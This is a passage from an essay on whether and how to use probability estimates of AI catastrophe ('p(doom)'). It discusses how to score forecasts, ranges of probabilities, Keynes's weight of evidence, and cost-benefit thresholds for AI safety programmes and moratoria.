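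One of Alexander's arguments is also weaker than it looks, because it too suffers from partition dependence. He says that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that we reject this figure because we know, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world. But if the same person had to choose between "AI destroys the world by accident", "AI destroys it deliberately" and "AI doesn't destroy it", she would give each a third, and destruction a total of 67%. The useful part of the argument is that we do know something, though forecasters disagree about how much that should change the estimate.

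### Testing judgement about rare disasters

Alexander's best evidence for trusting judgement is that skilled forecasters do well on one-off political events. If a group of leading forecasters such as Samotsvety gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader will do better over many such forecasts by using the group's numbers than by guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics, but they wouldn't believe a good election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land, because skill at forecasting elections doesn't imply skill at forecasting alien landings.

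Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument. Suppose forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event, while forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F is the better forecaster, but to be 95% sure that F would score better than G, we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

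That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, only 1% of which concern rare events, so luck hides the small difference in skill. Suppose they both answer the same 300 questions about independent events that F considers practically impossible and G puts at 1%. If none of them happens, G gave that result a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, while F gave it nearly 100%. We should then favour F by about 20 to 1. Researchers could therefore detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks in general, but not one who exaggerates only the risk of extinction from AI, so the fifth premise still holds.

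Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts of disaster upwards, because underestimating a rare event carries such a heavy penalty under the logarithmic score. They acknowledge in a note that someone unsure of the right probability does best by reporting the mean of the values she considers possible. But that mean is her real probability, as it was for the passenger boarding one of ten planes, so reporting it isn't a bias.

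### What people gain by exchanging numbers

Karger thinks the numbers can be useful even if they are wrong. He argued in his 2024 interview that congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but that people rarely state their starting belief. Once researchers publish what experts and superforecasters think, a politician can say she is much less worried than they are and explain what she thinks they missed. He compared this to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

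The 2023 project with sceptics and worried experts supports him. Without numbers for several dates, the sceptics might have seemed to think AI was safe, when they mostly expected trouble later.

But numbers help a discussion only if people understand them the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Khan's optimistic 15%. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, adds that most percentages the public hears from experts, such as the chance of rain or the risks of surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. People naturally assume the same about p(doom). If a financial adviser told a client that her savings had a 0.05% chance of disappearing, she would be angry to learn later that the adviser had guessed.

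Valentine suggests that researchers should say that there are no good models, that their colleagues disagree, and that they would say 20% if forced to choose. He admits that people rarely quote such a statement in full, and Hubinger's much shorter statement wasn't quoted in full either.

Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, fears that numbers will end the discussion. Drawing on Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, he argues that calculations make a political choice look technical, so people without the approved expertise lose their say in it. Whether numbers close the debate or open it, as Karger expects, probably depends on whether the reasons are published too. A politician can answer an argument about why safety tests will fail, but if she hears only that a famous scientist says 10%, she can do little except defer to him or dismiss him.

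Harford doubts that p(doom) estimates help people make better decisions. Some predictions do, he says, but others are small talk or ways to win attention or build a reputation. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, in which planners at a large mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, without asking what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would have left them unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Harford thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

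He would rather discuss how to regulate AI, how to protect people from foreseeable harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, and how to stop AI from killing everyone. A single p(doom) helps little with any of these, since people who give the same number can have very different dangers in mind. Yudkowsky, whose own estimate is above 95%, makes the same complaint in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*.

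But describing scenarios doesn't remove the need for probabilities. If the manufacturer had imagined a world of laptops and a world of mainframes, it would still have had to decide how many factories to convert, and the right number depended on how likely each world was. A government that can afford to inspect data centres or to protect hospitals from cyberattacks, but not both, has the same problem. It makes sense to describe the scenarios first and then ask how likely they are.

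### Ranges and the weight of evidence

Someone who finds "3%" too exact and "nobody knows" too vague can give a range, such as 0.4% to 30%. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability and represent the person's belief as a set of probabilities. That person should prefer one option to another if it does better under every probability in the set.

A range is one way to show how little evidence there is. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared an urn holding equal numbers of black and white balls with one holding them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is 50% for both urns, but we have more evidence about the first. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its weight.

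The difference in weight matters when we get new evidence. Suppose we draw ten balls from each urn, putting each ball back, and nine of the ten from each are white. For the first urn, the probability that the next ball is white is still 50%. For the second, it rises to 10/12, or about 83%, if we began by treating every proportion of white balls as equally likely.

Alexander uses similar examples to argue that a probability describes only the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. He is right that one number needn't convey both, but a government should ask before it does anything irreversible, because an estimate based on little evidence may soon change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who separate three aspects of confidence in an estimate: how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable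 opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two.

There are several standard objections to ranges. One is that a range gives no clear answer when some of its probabilities favour acting and others favour waiting. Another is that the end points are arbitrary, since a person who can't justify saying exactly 3% will find it just as hard to justify 0.4% and 30%.

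People who give a range of probabilities may also turn down a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Adam Elga shows this with a pair of bets. Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI treaty at 10% to 80%. One bet wins her $15 if there is no treaty and loses her $10 if there is. The other wins her $15 if there is a treaty and loses her $10 if there isn't. Together they guarantee her $5. But the first loses $5 on average if the probability of a treaty is 80%, and the second loses $7.50 on average if it is 10%, so her range allows her to refuse each of them. She can avoid this by considering the bets together, though governments often make related decisions years apart.

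A range as wide as 0% to 100% also makes learning impossible, because no new evidence can change it. A range of 0.4% to 30%, by contrast, becomes 3.9% to 81% after evidence that is ten times as likely when catastrophe is coming as when it isn't.

### A precaution worth taking above 1%

How much these problems matter depends on the decision. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a government is considering a $10 billion safety programme that would cut the probability of one, p, by a tenth. The programme's expected benefit is p × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or p × $1 trillion, so it is worth its cost if p is above 1%.

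| Forecaster's probability | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $4 billion | −$6 billion |
| 3% | $30 billion | +$20 billion |
| 30% | $300 billion | +$290 billion |

The forecasters at 3% and 30% both support the programme, so resolving their 27-percentage-point disagreement about p(doom) would not change this decision. Resolving the 2.6-point disagreement between the forecasters at 0.4% and 3% could change it, because only one of them supports the programme.

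A range works the same way. A government that accepts anything from 3% to 30% can approve the programme without choosing a number, even though the end points are arbitrary. With a range of 0.4% to 3%, it needs another rule. It could prepare for the worst probability in the range, but then it would act as if the probability were 3%. Or it could trust both forecasters equally and use their mean, 1.7%, which would favour the programme but reduce the range to a single number.

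The forecasters at 3% and 30% would disagree about more drastic measures. Suppose a moratorium on advanced AI would cost $1 trillion and halve the risk, so that it is worth its cost only if p is above 20%. The forecaster at 30% expects it to be worth $500 billion more than it costs, so she prefers it to the safety programme. The forecaster at 3% expects it to cost $850 billion more than it is worth.

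Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible would rule out both measures. Requiring a policy to be worth its cost at zero risk has the same effect as assuming that the risk is zero. The safety programme would qualify only if it had other benefits. If it also prevented $12 billion of ordinary cybercrime, for instance, it would be worthwhile even if an AI catastrophe were impossible, so nobody would need a p(doom) to support it. Governments should look for policies like this first. But following the advice would also mean rejecting any precaution that is useful only against catastrophe, including one that forecasters who put the risk at 3% and at 30% both consider well worth the cost.

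Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* suggests making decisions without probabilities, by criticising every option and choosing the one that best withstands criticism. Criticism is useful, but an obvious criticism of the safety programme is that the risk is too small to justify $10 billion, and its supporters can't answer that without saying roughly how large they think the risk is.

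The threshold also depends on what people value. If a government counted all the generations that extinction would prevent and put the loss at $10,000 trillion, the programme would be worthwhile above 0.001%, and all three forecasters would support it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. As the estimated loss grows, the disagreement between 0.4% and 30% matters less, but the decision may depend on whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion, which nobody can estimate.

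### When the overall probability drops out

Some choices don't depend on the overall probability. If two programmes cost the same and one cuts the risk by a tenth while the other cuts it by a twentieth, the first is better whether the risk is 0.4% or 30%. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* recommends conditional forecasts partly because people can use them to rank risks without agreeing on absolute levels. A commenter on *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* goes further, saying that a decision maker who can halve a risk doesn't need to know its size. That is true if halving the risk has no drawbacks. Otherwise, as with the moratorium, whether to do it depends on the size of the risk.

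Some decisions similarly don't depend on the probability of wise navigation. Two people compared earlier both had a p(doom) of 30%, but one thought humanity was 40% likely to decide wisely and the other 74%. Suppose both expect a project to raise the chance of wise decisions by one percentage point, without changing how often wise or unwise decisions succeed. The first thinks wisdom adds 29 points to the chance of a good result, so the project adds 0.29 points. The second thinks wisdom adds 67.5 points, so the project adds about 0.68. Neither calculation uses the 40% or the 74%, so to decide whether to fund the project, they should discuss how much wisdom helps.

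People can also agree about what to do while disagreeing about the risk. Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that in AI Impacts's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, while 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. The 72% probably includes many who put the chance below 10%. The XPT's superforecasters and experts disagreed about the risk, but both groups treated AI as a priority for extra resources.

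Research, too, is valuable only if its result could change a decision. Suppose the forecaster at 0.4% thinks a study has a 10% chance of raising her estimate to 3%, and would otherwise lower it slightly. At 3%, she would support the $10 billion programme, which she now opposes, and expect a net benefit of $20 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $2 billion to her. For the forecaster at 30%, the study is worth nothing for this decision if no result could bring her estimate below 1%.

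All these calculations assumed that the programme's effect was known. If it cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%, and the forecasters at 3% and 30% would no longer agree. Governments therefore need forecasts of what particular policies would do. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, complained that nobody had tied AI forecasting questions to specific decisions closely enough to make the questions very valuable. Karger seems to share this concern. According to Harvard Kennedy School, he told the June 2026 panel that researchers should start from questions policymakers care about.

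Conditional forecasts are harder to make and to check. According to Alexander, AI forecasters tested by the Forecasting Research Institute in about late 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, as in the licensing law example, because the condition may be evidence about the danger. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study the problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real AI policy.
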